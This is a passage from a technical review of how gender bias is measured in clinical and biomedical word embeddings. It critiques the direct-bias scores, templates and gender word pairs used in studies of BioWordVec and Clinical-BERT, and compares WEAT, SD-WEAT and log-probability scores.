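- For personality traits, only "X is a type of personality traits".

These templates may not be neutral, even though none contains a gendered word. BERT mixes information from the surrounding words into the vector for X, so if the model associates "depression" more with male words, some of that association can pass into the vector for every term on the list.

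A sentence template can raise the bias score even when the words themselves haven't changed. Suppose two words have cosines of +0.03 and −0.03 with the gender direction, where positive means female, for a direct-bias score of 0.03. A template that shifts both cosines by +0.05 makes them +0.08 and +0.02. The score rises to 0.05, and both words now lean female. The shared template also makes the words more alike, so a long list gives less independent evidence than its length suggests.

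Each category had its own template in 2021, so a difference between the Clinical-BERT scores for personality traits and mental disorders may come from the wording of the templates. For example, only one of those two templates mentions diagnosis codes. Some of the sentences are also odd or false, such as "Falling asleep is a synonym of depression", and BERT's training data contained few like them.

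The gender words need sentences as well. Sogancioglu and Kaya used pairs such as "he is a man" and "she is a woman". Each pair changes two words at once, so the vector for "he" is also influenced by "man". This probably makes the pairs more consistent with one another than they would be in ordinary text, which would make the first principal component look stronger than it should. The pattern also doesn't suit all ten pairs, since "herself is a woman" is ungrammatical.

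BERT produces a vector at each of its layers, and it splits a rare term such as "dyspareunia" into several pieces, each with its own vector. The papers don't specify which layer's vectors were used or how the pieces were combined, so another team could follow the published descriptions and get different scores.

### How much depends on the defining pairs?

In the most direct test of how word choice affects the score, *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) used each of the ten standard gendered word pairs by itself to score 320 professions in the Google News vectors. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs. Fleiss' kappa for agreement on the direction was 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

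Switching from one word pair to another also changed the size of the scores. Zhang and colleagues counted a change as relevant if it was at least 0.053, the standard deviation of the scores among 48,088 frequent words. On average, 69% of the switches produced a relevant change.

They also compared each pair with its capitalised form and tested whether the pairs could recognise words of known gender. The results for five of the pairs, again as kappa values, show how uneven the standard list is:

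| Pair | Agreement with its capitalised form | Animal names (hen, rooster) | Stereotyped traits (compassionate, assertive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| she/he | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| woman/man | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| mother/father | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| gal/guy | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| female/male | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The animal test is a little unfair because words such as "lion" can refer to either sex. Still, the pair "female/male", which looks the most natural for medical text, did worst on that test by a wide margin and scored close to chance on the traits.

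Small changes to the target word also affected the score. With the pair she/he, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female. Averaged over the pairs, the agreement between a profession and its plural was 0.46, and between a profession and the same word in capitals only 0.29. The result for capitals is relevant to hospital notes, which contain many headings in capitals.

The angles between the difference vectors explain much of this. The ten vectors have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is high for word vectors but still corresponds to an angle of 60°. Two directions put a randomly oriented word on opposite sides with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°, here one third. Random word vectors would therefore give a kappa of about 0.33, only somewhat lower than the kappa for the professions.

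The clinical studies combine all ten pairs, which should make the direction more stable. In a rough calculation, if the ten differences are equally long and any two have a cosine of 0.5, the first principal component explains 55% of their variation, which fits the "more than half" that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Replacing all ten pairs with ten others of the same quality would then give a new direction with a cosine of about 0.91 with the old one, and about 14% of randomly oriented words would switch between the F and M labels. Most of these words would have had scores close to zero, so the average absolute score of a long list is more reliable than the label of a single word.

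In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) used 23 gender pairs on embeddings trained on Wikipedia and two Reddit forums. They found acceptable consistency across the pairs, with a Cronbach's alpha of mostly 0.7 or higher. Both this finding and Zhang's can be right, because alpha describes the reliability of the average over all the pairs and rises with their number. With 23 pairs, an average correlation of just 0.09 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.7, so single pairs can disagree badly while the average is fairly steady.

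The same study trained each embedding 32 times, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting values. Most words and pairs kept similar scores, with an intraclass correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean identical results). Scores for rare words were less stable. The share of words with a correlation below 0.5 was about ten times as high in the full Wikipedia vocabulary as among 10,000 common words, though still only 0.1%. Many clinical terms are rare in general text, and each downloadable embedding, such as BioWordVec, comes from a single training run, so users can't tell from it alone how much its scores would change if it were retrained.

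Bias scores varied more with the choice of formula than with the random seed. Du and colleagues compared the difference in cosines with two other formulas, one that keeps the length of the word's vector and one that counts gendered neighbours. Scores from the formulas correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words, but for individual words, their agreement across gender pairs was mostly low.

### Words that fit one corpus and not another

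In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) studied the reuse of lists of "seed" words, the words that define a group or concept. They gathered 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers, seven of which had taken lists from earlier bias research. They worry that a list can fit the text it was made for but fail elsewhere.

One test compared six published lists of female words with a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar results in embeddings trained on reviews of romance novels, but their results varied widely in embeddings trained on reviews of history books and biographies. A researcher comparing the two genres could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which list they picked.

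They also shuffled the standard gender pairs, so that "she" might end up opposite "father", and the dominant first component disappeared. Correct pairing cancels what the two words have in common, such as being pronouns or family terms, whereas shuffled pairs can differ in these ways too. This is a reason for caution about the 2021 clinical study, which by its own description ran PCA on the gender words without pairing them. However, a dominant component does not guarantee that the method has worked. For words about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", the shuffled pairs produced a *stronger* first component than the correct ones.

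Antoniak and Mimno also found that the first component explains less when the two sides of a comparison have similar vectors, with a correlation of −0.67 for artificial word lists in Wikipedia text. *[Re] Badder Seeds*, a replication by van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), confirmed most of their findings, including this trend in Wikipedia and *New York Times* text. In the book reviews, the trend was almost absent or slightly reversed, so a rule for spotting bad word lists in one corpus may not work in another.

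These tests all used static embeddings of general English. For contextual embeddings, *Bad Seeds* cites Sedoc and Ungar, who found that names and pronouns can produce different directions and that the direction sometimes reflects age instead of gender.

### Gender words in medical text

Several of the ten standard pairs contain words that are used differently in medical writing. In biology papers, "daughter" often refers to a cell after division. In lowercased text, "gal" can be galactose, and "his" can be the amino acid histidine or the bundle of His in the heart. "Male" and "female" frequently describe laboratory rats.

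In an adult's hospital notes, "mother" usually refers to a relative in the family history, but in a newborn's notes it refers to the person who gave birth. MIMIC-III replaces patients' names with placeholders, so Clinical-BERT must have learned "Mary" and "John" largely from the books and Wikipedia articles used to train the original BERT.

In clinical notes, "female" and "male" are often entries in a form. The gender terms that Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah replaced in their notes include the record fields "Sex: F" and "Sex: M". A word in a fixed heading has the same neighbours in thousands of notes, such as a date of birth or the name of a hospital service, so its vector reflects the layout of the form. Much of this effect should cancel between the two words because both sexes share the form, but less of the words' context is about the patient.

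The most common gender marker in clinical notes may be a single letter, as in "68 yo F" for a 68-year-old woman, but none of the ten word pairs contains it. Including F/M in the list would add noise, because "F" can also stand for Fahrenheit or for the French scale of catheter sizes. The Utrecht group removes single characters, including any free-standing "F", from the classifier's input. Nurses write "pt" (patient) instead of "she", which leaves fewer pronouns near the symptoms. "Pt" can also mean physical therapy or prothrombin time (a blood-clotting test).

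Anatomical words can raise a bias score even when no stereotype is involved. "Uterus" and "prostate" are strongly and correctly gendered, and they appear near many symptoms. A symptom word may therefore lean female in a clinical embedding because doctors write about it in gynaecological notes.

Sogancioglu and Kaya report that the first principal component's lead over the others was smaller in BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT than in their general counterparts, which suggests that the standard pairs fit medical text less well. The unusual uses of the gender words could explain this, though nobody has tested it. A smaller lead makes the gender direction less certain. Under the same assumptions as before, if the first component explained 35% of the variation instead of 55%, the direction from a fresh set of ten pairs would have a cosine of only 0.79 with the old one. About 21% of randomly oriented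 words would then change sides, compared with 14% when the first component explains 55%.

### Checks before trusting a score

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) points out that the field has no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs. But the known weaknesses suggest some practical tests that require no patient labels and little computing time.

Researchers should compute the gender direction separately from several sets of word pairs, for example pronouns only, family words only, and terms common in records, such as woman/man and female/male. Leaving out each of the ten standard pairs in turn shows whether any one pair dominates the result. If "depressed" leans male with the pronouns but female with the family words, its gender lean depends on the word set, and labeling it M or F would be misleading.

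The dictionary needs similar treatment. Drawing its terms at random with replacement a thousand times, and recalculating the score each time, gives a range for the score. Near-duplicates such as "feeling sad" and "feeling sad or blue" should be drawn or left out together, or the range will be too narrow. It also helps to score anatomical and sex-specific terms separately, because one disease with a cosine of 0.30 adds 0.02 to the average for a list of 15.

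The random comparison words must match the dictionary in form as well as frequency. For "bipolar disorder", a suitable control is a random word followed by "disorder", averaged in the same way. For BERT, a control sentence could be "Carpet is a synonym of depression." If sentences with unrelated words score as high as those with symptoms, the score comes from the template. Repeating the test with sentences closer to real notes, such as "Pt reports X", shows how much the result depends on the wording.

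Researchers need to report enough detail for others to repeat the calculation. Antoniak and Mimno ask them to publish every word list in full, with the reasons for it. For clinical embeddings, researchers should also report which terms had no vector, the exact sentences used for both the gender words and the target words, and which BERT layer the vectors came from.

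## What do direct-bias scores show about clinical embeddings?

Sogancioglu and colleagues (2021) calculated direct-bias scores for three medical categories in BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT. The last row of the table gives the score that random vectors of the same length would get.

| Category | Terms | BioWordVec | Clinical-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 221 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Sexually transmitted diseases | 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
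| Personality traits | 639 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| *Random vectors (expected)* | | *0.056* | *0.029* |

The study concludes that BioWordVec is the more biased embedding in all three categories. But for sexually transmitted diseases, both embeddings' scores round to 0.04, so any difference between them is less than 0.01.

Of the six scores, only BioWordVec's 0.08 for mental disorders is clearly above the random level. Even this score needs some caution, because many of the 221 names contain the word "disorder" and the list includes sex-specific conditions such as dyspareunia. BioWordVec's other two scores are below the random level. Clinical-BERT's 0.04 for sexually transmitted diseases is 1.4 times the random level, but random lists of only 15 terms would typically score from 0.018 to 0.040.

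Sogancioglu and colleagues attribute Clinical-BERT's lower scores to its use of context. Their example is "autistic", which people use both as a diagnosis and as an insult. Only a contextual embedding can represent the two uses differently. Context may well lower the scores, but the difference in vector length alone would produce a gap of about the same size. Averaged over the three categories, BioWordVec scores 1.7 times as high as Clinical-BERT. Random vectors with 200 entries, as in BioWordVec, score 1.96 times as high as random vectors with 768, as in Clinical-BERT.

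### Depression words in four embeddings

Sogancioglu and Kaya scored the list of depression symptoms in two clinical or biomedical embeddings and two general ones. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah report the same pattern.

| Embedding | Direct-bias score | Reported lean | Expected for random vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWordVec | 0.09 | male | 0.056 | 1.6 |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04 | male | 0.029 | 1.4 |
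| word2vec (Google News) | 0.04 | female | 0.046 | 0.9 |
| BERT | 0.02 | female | 0.029 | 0.7 |

The direct-bias scores support a finding of gender bias only for BioWordVec, although Sogancioglu and Kaya report bias in all four embeddings. If the many near-duplicates on the symptom list make it equivalent to 15 independent terms, random lists in BioWordVec would rarely score above 0.078, so its score of 0.09 still stands out. Clinical-BERT's score equals its corresponding limit of 0.040. Word2vec and BERT score lower than random vectors would, so their direct-bias scores are not evidence of bias.

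Direct-bias scores also don't prove that the two general embeddings are unbiased. If 108 symptom words all leaned female by 0.04 in word2vec, the direct-bias score would be 0.04, which is below the random level. But random words would lean in both directions, so their signed average would typically be within about 0.006 of zero. A signed average of 0.04 would be overwhelming evidence of a female lean. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, call such a shared lean "skew" and distinguish it from "stereotype", where some groups of words lean female and others male. The labels "male" and "female" in the table are claims about skew, which the direct-bias score can't measure. Signed averages could measure it, but the Utrecht papers don't give them.

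The finding that clinical embeddings lean male on depression and general ones lean female is also based only on these labels. Four labels are weak evidence. If each were assigned by a coin toss, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the clinical embeddings all leaned one way and the general ones all leaned the other.

Sogancioglu and Kaya warn that static and contextual embeddings are not directly comparable, but they still list the lower scores of contextual embeddings among their conclusions. When the scores are compared with the random level, the embeddings divide by training text rather than by type. The clinical and biomedical ones score above that level, and the general ones score below it.

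Comparisons between embeddings of the same type are safer. The difference in vector length alone would make BioWordVec's score about 1.2 times word2vec's, but it is more than twice as high. BERT and Clinical-BERT have vectors of the same length, and the researchers used the same template sentence for both, so length can't explain why one scores 0.02 and the other 0.04.

### Why the random level is less reliable for BERT

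BERT's vectors don't have the even spread that the random level assumes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews evidence that BERT's vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity.

This can lower or raise a direct-bias score, depending on where the cone points. Suppose unrelated words have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, so about half of each vector's squared length lies along a direction they all share. If that direction is at a right angle to the gender direction, only the other half can contribute to the score, and the random level falls from 0.029 to about 0.020. Clinical-BERT's 0.04 would then be twice the random level. But if the shared direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the gender direction, every word gets a score of around 0.07 toward the same gender.

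A few entries of the vector cause most of the problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, removed the five entries that contributed most to the cosines in each model. The average similarity between unrelated words was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model they tested. The dominant entries differed between models and layers, so they could also distort a comparison between BERT and Clinical-BERT. Recalculating the depression scores without these entries would be a quick way to check for this.

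### Five diagnoses with their signs

The 2021 study also gives signed projections for five diagnoses, with positive numbers meaning female. The last column shows which gender receives each diagnosis more often, according to the medical sources the study cites.

| Diagnosis | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec | More often diagnosed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.11 | −0.01 | women |
| Schizophrenia | +0.04 | +0.06 | neither |
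| Bipolar disorder | +0.06 | +0.09 | neither |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | +0.09 | +0.15 | neither |
| Antisocial personality disorder | +0.10 | +0.19 | men |

Antisocial personality disorder is the only one of the five diagnoses that men receive more often than women, yet it leans furthest towards the female side in both embeddings. The study's discussion doesn't mention this.

Most of these projections are within the range expected by chance. More than 99.7% of cosines between random vectors lie within three standard deviations of zero. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on search engines, uses three standard deviations as its threshold for significance. That threshold is about 0.21 for BioWordVec and 0.108 for Clinical-BERT. Only "depression" in Clinical-BERT reaches it, and only barely. In BioWordVec, "depression" is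 practically neutral, although this embedding has the highest score for depression symptoms.

On the other hand, both embeddings rank the five diagnoses in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The agreement probably has a common cause, but that cause may be the wording of the diagnoses rather than medicine. The two diagnoses with the lowest projections, depression and schizophrenia, are single words, while the other three names contain "disorder". If the researchers entered these names in full and "disorder" itself has a female-leaning projection, this would explain much of the order, including the odd result for antisocial personality disorder. Measuring the projection of "disorder" by itself would help settle the question.

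### Accurate and conflicting associations

Sogancioglu and colleagues count a disease's lean toward one gender as conflicting unless statistics show a higher rate of the disease in that gender. By this definition, all ten projections in the table are conflicting except perhaps BioWordVec's for depression, which is too close to zero to count as a lean.

The researchers selected these diagnoses from a much longer list to illustrate conflicts, so the table doesn't show how common conflicts are. For the three diagnoses that women and men receive equally often, any lean toward one gender would be inaccurate. Trained vectors are almost never exactly neutral, so almost every disease with equal rates will count as conflicting unless the definition allows a margin around zero.

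The distinction also can't be applied to the category averages, because they have no sign to show whether a category leans male or female. It is therefore unclear whether sexually transmitted diseases have the female lean that Sogancioglu and colleagues would consider accurate.

The study's introduction gives breast cancer and anxiety as examples of accurate female associations, but the study reports no score for either, and none of its three word lists covers cancer. Breast cancer should be the easiest case, since women account for more than 99% of the forecast cases the study cites.

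Even a strong female lean for "breast cancer" wouldn't show that the embedding reflects who gets the disease. In BioWordVec, the phrase's vector would be the average of the vectors for "breast" and "cancer". "Breast" may well lean female for anatomical reasons, and the phrase would then lean female regardless of how many women and men get the disease. The definition also doesn't account for the size of the lean. Breast cancer has about 140 female cases for every male one, yet scores of +0.01 and +0.30 would both count as accurate.

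A better test would compare the projections of many diseases with the share of women among their patients. Valentini and colleagues cite a similar comparison for occupations, in which Garg and colleagues (2018) found that the gender lean of occupations in historical texts followed the percentage of women employed in them.

Depression is harder to assess because the benchmark, the difference in rates between women and men, is in doubt. *Quantifying 60 Years of Gender Bias in Biomedical Research with Word Embeddings* (Rios, Joshi and Shin, 2020) cites evidence that women are almost twice as likely as men to have had depression. But if 10% of women and 10% of men were depressed, and doctors recognised the illness in 60% of these women and 30% of these men, the records would show depression in 6% of women and 3% of men. An embedding that associated depression with women would match the records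 but conflict with the true rates.

Sogancioglu and colleagues suggest that women and men may cope differently with similar underlying problems, so that some men with depression are diagnosed with substance abuse instead. This makes it unclear how to judge a female lean. The male lean they found in Clinical-BERT is easier to judge because it conflicts with the records, and also with the true rates unless depression is actually more common in men.

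The right benchmark also depends on the population. For sexually transmitted diseases, the study's benchmark relies partly on research from Peru and India, where women were more likely to carry an infection. But *Hurtful Words* reports that in the Boston intensive-care records, 64.6% of the patients whose discharge notes mention HIV are men. A male lean for "HIV" in Clinical-BERT would therefore match the hospital's patients but conflict with the study's benchmark.

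### Why would clinical embeddings lean male on depression?

Only 44% of the intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III are female, but the male majority isn't enough to explain why "depression" leans male. Embedding algorithms largely adjust for how common each word is, so the higher overall frequency of "he" than "she" matters less than whether depression comes up proportionally more often in notes about men.

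The available counts, however, show higher rates of depression and of mental illness overall among women than among men. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah trained and tested their depression classifier on notes with either a depression label or no condition at all. The depression label appeared on 110 of the 239 notes about women (46%) and 121 of the 332 notes about men (36%). *Hurtful Words* reports that women make up 51.6% of the MIMIC-III patients with mental illness, well above their share of all patients.

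The 2021 study states the opposite, that men in MIMIC-III receive more diagnoses of mental disorders than women, probably because it used the hospital's billing categories, which count alcohol and drug disorders as mental disorders. *Hurtful Words* counts addiction separately, and 57.4% of the patients in that group are men. Sogancioglu and colleagues themselves suggest that most of the men have drug-related diagnoses and most of the women have depression, bipolar disorder or anxiety. If so, an embedding that reflected its training notes should place "depression" on the female side.

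Yet *Hurtful Words* also found a male lean, using a different clinical BERT and a different measure, the model's predictions for a missing gender word. Before training on the hospital notes, the model favoured female words in sentences about mental illness, and afterwards it favoured male ones. (Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah cite this result as a lean towards women, but the published scores show the reverse.) After the training, the model favoured male words for seven of the eight topics tested, including diabetes and hypertension, so the shift looks more like a general preference for male words than something the model learned about psychiatric patients.

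Word frequency could produce such a pull, at least in static embeddings, where frequent words tend to lean male even in shuffled text. In the Google News vectors, the 100 most frequent words lean strongly male, while less frequent words lean slightly female. The reported female lean of depression words in word2vec may therefore only reflect how uncommon they are in the news. Depression words are more common in medical abstracts, which could shift them towards the male side. This would fit the difference between word2vec and BioWordVec, but only if male gender words are also more frequent than female ones in PubMed. Nobody has tested this effect in Clinical-BERT.

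The Utrecht group probably used the version of BioWordVec trained only on PubMed. If so, intensive-care patients can't explain its male lean. A common explanation for bias in medical literature is the absence of women from research. *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias* (2024) describes how clinical trials excluded women for decades, partly because of uncertainty about how the menstrual cycle would affect results, and argues that embeddings may perpetuate such biases.

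For mental disorders, however, the gap is small. Feldman, Ammar and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Sex Bias in Clinical Studies at Scale With Automated Data Extraction*, used software to read the numbers of female and male participants from tables in 43,135 published articles. Women made up 47% of participants in the average study of mental disorders and 48% of people with these disorders worldwide. For cardiovascular disease, the figures were 37% and 51%. Depression could still be an exception within the broad category of mental disorders, but these data give no reason to expect that.

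Rios and colleagues examined PubMed more directly by training separate embeddings on the abstracts of each decade and ranking words from the names of mental disorders by their signed projections. The ten most male words in the 2000–2010 embedding included "mood" and "depressive", which seems to support the Utrecht result, but they also included "bulimia", "binge" and "nervosa", which had been the three most female words in the 1990s.

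Occupations also switched sides, with "soldier" and "baker" moving from male to female and "counselor" and "dentist" from female to male. This may be because the principal component's sign was reversed for that decade, in which case "depressive" would lean female. A few words don't fit this explanation, such as "gambling", which stayed on the male side in the following decade. Either way, the list is weak evidence that depression leans male in PubMed.

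Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah suggest that symptoms may simply appear more often with male pronouns than with female ones in both PubMed and MIMIC-III. They didn't count these co-occurrences, although it would be easy to do so. Valentini and colleagues give a suitable measure, the logarithm of how often a word appears near male words relative to how often it appears near female words, adjusted for how common the two sets of gender words are. In their shuffled texts, this measure skewed slightly male but didn't clearly depend on word frequency.

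Another untested possibility is that much of the "depression" in medical text doesn't refer to mood. Doctors write about ST depression, a change in the electrocardiogram that can indicate a lack of blood flow to the heart, and about respiratory depression, or slowed breathing. "Depressed" can also describe heart function or consciousness. Men make up 58.7% of the MIMIC-III patients with heart disease in *Hurtful Words*, and they outnumber women in the cardiovascular studies that Feldman and colleagues examined. The heart-related sense could therefore make the word score as more male in both kinds of text.

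This would affect BioWordVec most, because it has a single vector for all of a word's senses. In Clinical-BERT, the template sentence calls depression a mental health disorder, which should favour the psychiatric sense, though perhaps not completely. In the later studies, the template contained "depression", so the heart-related sense could also have influenced the results for the whole symptom list. A study could show how much of the male lean comes from psychiatric language by replacing "depression" with "major depressive disorder" in the template and scoring "hopeless" and "sad" separately from "depressed" and "lethargic".

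## Do other measures of gender association agree?

The evidence that clinical embeddings link depression with men comes mostly from direct-bias scores, which have no sign and depend on the length of the vectors. Other metrics avoid both problems but measure slightly different things.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017, modelled on a psychological test of how people pair concepts. It needs four word lists. Two are target sets, X and Y, such as words for depression and for heart disease. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as female and male words. Each target word w gets an association score:

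s(w, A, B) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The effect size d then compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

With equally large target sets, d lies between −2 and +2. If A is female and B is male, a positive d means that the words in X lean more female than those in Y, though they may still lean male. Suppose two depression words have association scores of −0.02 and −0.04, and two heart-disease words have −0.06 and −0.08. All four lean male, yet d is 0.04/0.022, or about +1.8, because the depression words lean male less strongly. Direct bias has no comparison set, so it would count all four leans.

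A lean toward one gender that every word in the embedding shares therefore cancels out of WEAT. The overall size of the cosines also cancels out, since dividing all four scores by ten would leave d at 1.8. This removes most of the effect of vector length, but it also lets tiny differences produce a large d if they are consistent.

WEAT uses a permutation test to judge significance. It redistributes the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counts how often the difference exceeds the observed one. The four target words in the example can be divided equally between X and Y in six ways. Even the most extreme split would come up by chance one time in six, so the effect size of 1.8 isn't significant. The test is also one-sided, so a strong association in the unexpected direction gets a p-value close to 1. Schröder and colleagues point out that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype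 exists but can't prove that there is none. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

### SD-WEAT and sex differences in disease

WEAT can compare only two groups at a time. Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, remove this restriction with a variant called SD-WEAT. They pool all the attribute words, draw four at random, split them into two pairs and calculate the effect size, d. They do this 100 times and use the standard deviation of d as the score. If the attribute words differ in how they relate to the diseases, d varies widely between draws and the score is high. To test significance, they compare the score with those from pairs of random dictionary words.

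The pool can hold words for any number of groups, but the score no longer has a sign, so a model that linked prostate cancer with women would score as high as one that linked it with men. Many draws also don't contrast the genders. With eight female and eight male words in the pool, only about 14% of draws set two female words against two male ones. In 29%, each side has one female and one male word, and in another 8% all four words have the same gender. In such draws, other differences between the words, such as between pronouns and family terms, contribute to the score.

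Gray and Wu (2025) applied SD-WEAT to medicine in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*. Their first benchmark has diseases nearly exclusive to one sex (a ratio of at least 99 to 1), the second adds diseases with a ratio of at least 3 to 1, and the third has diseases about equally common in both sexes. Asterisks mark scores significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Training text | 99:1 or more | 3:1 or more | 1.25:1 or less |
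|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | web pages | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 |
| BERT | books, Wikipedia | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 |
| LegalBERT | legal texts | 0.400* | 0.200 | 0.749 |
| BioBERT | BERT's text, then PubMed | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 |
| GPT-2 | web pages | 0.449* | 0.248 | 0.588 |
| BioGPT | PubMed | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* |

Gray and Wu conclude that models trained on biomedical text capture sex differences in disease better than general ones. The matched pairs fit this conclusion, as BioBERT scores higher than BERT on the first two benchmarks and BioGPT scores higher than GPT-2. But GloVe, a static embedding trained on general web text, nearly equals BioGPT on the first benchmark and scores higher than every other model on the second. Many of the diseases are easy cases because their names contain a sex-specific organ, as in ovarian and prostate cancer.

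The size of a score is hard to interpret by itself. BERT's highest gender score, 0.938, was for diseases that are about equally common in women and men, although this score wasn't significant. In a control test that paired the sex-specific diseases with words for ethnic groups, BERT scored a significant 0.700, higher than the 0.537 it scored for the same diseases with gender words. For BioBERT, Gray and Wu did check the direction of the association, by adding sixteen neutral words such as "rock" and "laptop" to the pool. They found that "woman", "she" and "her" had some of the strongest associations with the female diseases.

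WEAT and SD-WEAT can also contradict each other, although Gray and colleagues found a correlation of 0.786 between them on ten standard tests with GloVe. On a BioBERT test that compares mental and physical illnesses by how "temporary" or "permanent" they are, WEAT gives 0.01, or no effect, while SD-WEAT gives a significant 0.59. On another BioBERT test, which compares European and African names by pleasantness, the WEAT result is highly significant and the SD-WEAT result isn't.

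None of this settles the question about depression. Depression is almost twice as common in women as in men, so it falls between the second and third benchmarks.

### The log-probability bias score

BERT learned to fill gaps in sentences, so its associations can be tested without comparing vectors. Kurita and colleagues proposed such a test in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019). For the word "programmer", it works as follows:

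1. Take the sentence "he is a programmer", hide "he", and record the probability that BERT assigns to "he" in the gap.
2. Hide "programmer" as well and record the probability of "he" again. This is the prior, or how likely "he" is when BERT knows nothing about the job.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm. A positive result means that "programmer" makes "he" more likely.
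4. Repeat this for "she" and subtract the result from the one for "he".

score = log [p(he, given programmer) / p(he)] − log [p(she, given programmer) / p(she)]

Suppose the prior is 0.20 for "he" and 0.10 for "she", and that "programmer" changes these to 0.30 and 0.05. The odds of "he" against "she" triple, from 2:1 to 6:1, so the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Without step 2, BERT's general preference for "he" would count as bias against women programmers.

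*Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of bias tests for contextual models, calls Kurita and colleagues' score the most substantial departure from WEAT, because it uses probabilities instead of distances between vectors. The score may also be more sensitive. According to *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), Kurita and colleagues found significant bias in BERT that WEAT had missed when applied to the vectors from BERT's last layer. However, the score needs a model whose predictions depend on context, so, as *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) notes, it can't be used on static embeddings such as BioWordVec.

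### What hospital notes did to the scores

*Hurtful Words* applies the log-probability score to SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, and to a clinical BERT made by training SciBERT further on the MIMIC-III notes. The test sentences imitate those notes, with abbreviations such as "yo" for "year old" and "hx" for "history". The study scores male and female words separately, and the table shows the male score minus the female score, so positive numbers mean a male lean. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 1% level.

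| Topic | SciBERT | After training on notes | Change | Men among patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | −0.19 | +1.86* | +2.05 | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | +1.07* | +1.22 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | +0.84* | +0.87 | 55.8% |
| Heart disease | −0.13* | +0.62* | +0.75 | 58.7% |
| "Do not resuscitate" | +0.04 | +0.72* | +0.68 | 51.9% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | +0.65 | 56.9% |
| Addiction | −0.11 | +0.54* | +0.65 | 57.4% |
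| Mental illness | −0.25* | +0.35* | +0.60 | 48.4% |

The gender difference is significant for two of the eight topics in SciBERT and for seven in the clinical BERT. For mental illness, the clinical BERT's score is 0.084 for male words and −0.263 for female words, so mentioning a mental illness makes male words slightly more likely and female words less likely. The difference of 0.35 corresponds to a rise of about 40% in the odds of a male word over a female one. SciBERT leans female on this topic, which may explain the misreading by Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah.

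*Hurtful Words* interprets the change as the model learning which gender is in the majority for each condition. The results only partly support this. HIV, the topic with the most male patients, moved furthest towards men, and mental illness, the only one with a female majority, moved least. But the six topics in between don't follow the order of their shares of male patients, and the rank correlation between the change and the share of men is only about 0.45. Mental illness even moved towards men despite its female majority, which again suggests a general shift towards male words, modified by the makeup of each patient group.

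Correcting for the prior removes only the general preference for male words that the model shows when the medical term is hidden. If almost any diagnosis makes the clinical BERT expect a man, every topic will still lean male. There is also some doubt about how the study calculated the prior, because its printed pseudocode puts the medical term into the sentence before reading off the prior, which would defeat the purpose of the correction. This is probably a slip in the pseudocode, since the text describes the scores as adjusted for the prior and cites Kurita's method.

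The significance tests somewhat overstate the evidence because they treat each sentence as a separate observation. Many of the 9,000 sentences about mental illness differ only in details such as the patient's age or the wording of the diagnosis. Still, both models received the same sentences, so the comparison before and after training is fairer than one between unrelated models.

Mental illness leans male, with a score of 0.35, but that is less than half the average of the other seven topics (0.78), and only painkillers score lower. A WEAT-style comparison with heart disease, for example, would probably rate mental illness as more female. The same model can therefore associate mental illness with men or with women, depending on whether the measure compares its score with zero or with the scores of other diseases.

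### Sixty years of medical abstracts

Rios and colleagues trained separate embeddings on PubMed abstracts from each decade between 1960 and 2020, about 26 million articles in total, and applied three measures to them. On WEAT, the association of men with careers and women with family mostly weakened over time, though it was strong in the 1990s, with an effect size above 1.5. The association of men with strength also weakened. Women were associated with mathematics and men with art in every decade, and the association of men with intelligence and women with appearance grew sharply in the 1990s.

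WEAT was less suitable for mental disorders because there is no obvious opposite set to compare them with. Rios and colleagues used the Embedding Coherence Test instead. This test averages the vectors of the male words and, separately, those of the female words. It then ranks the target words by their similarity to each average and calculates the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

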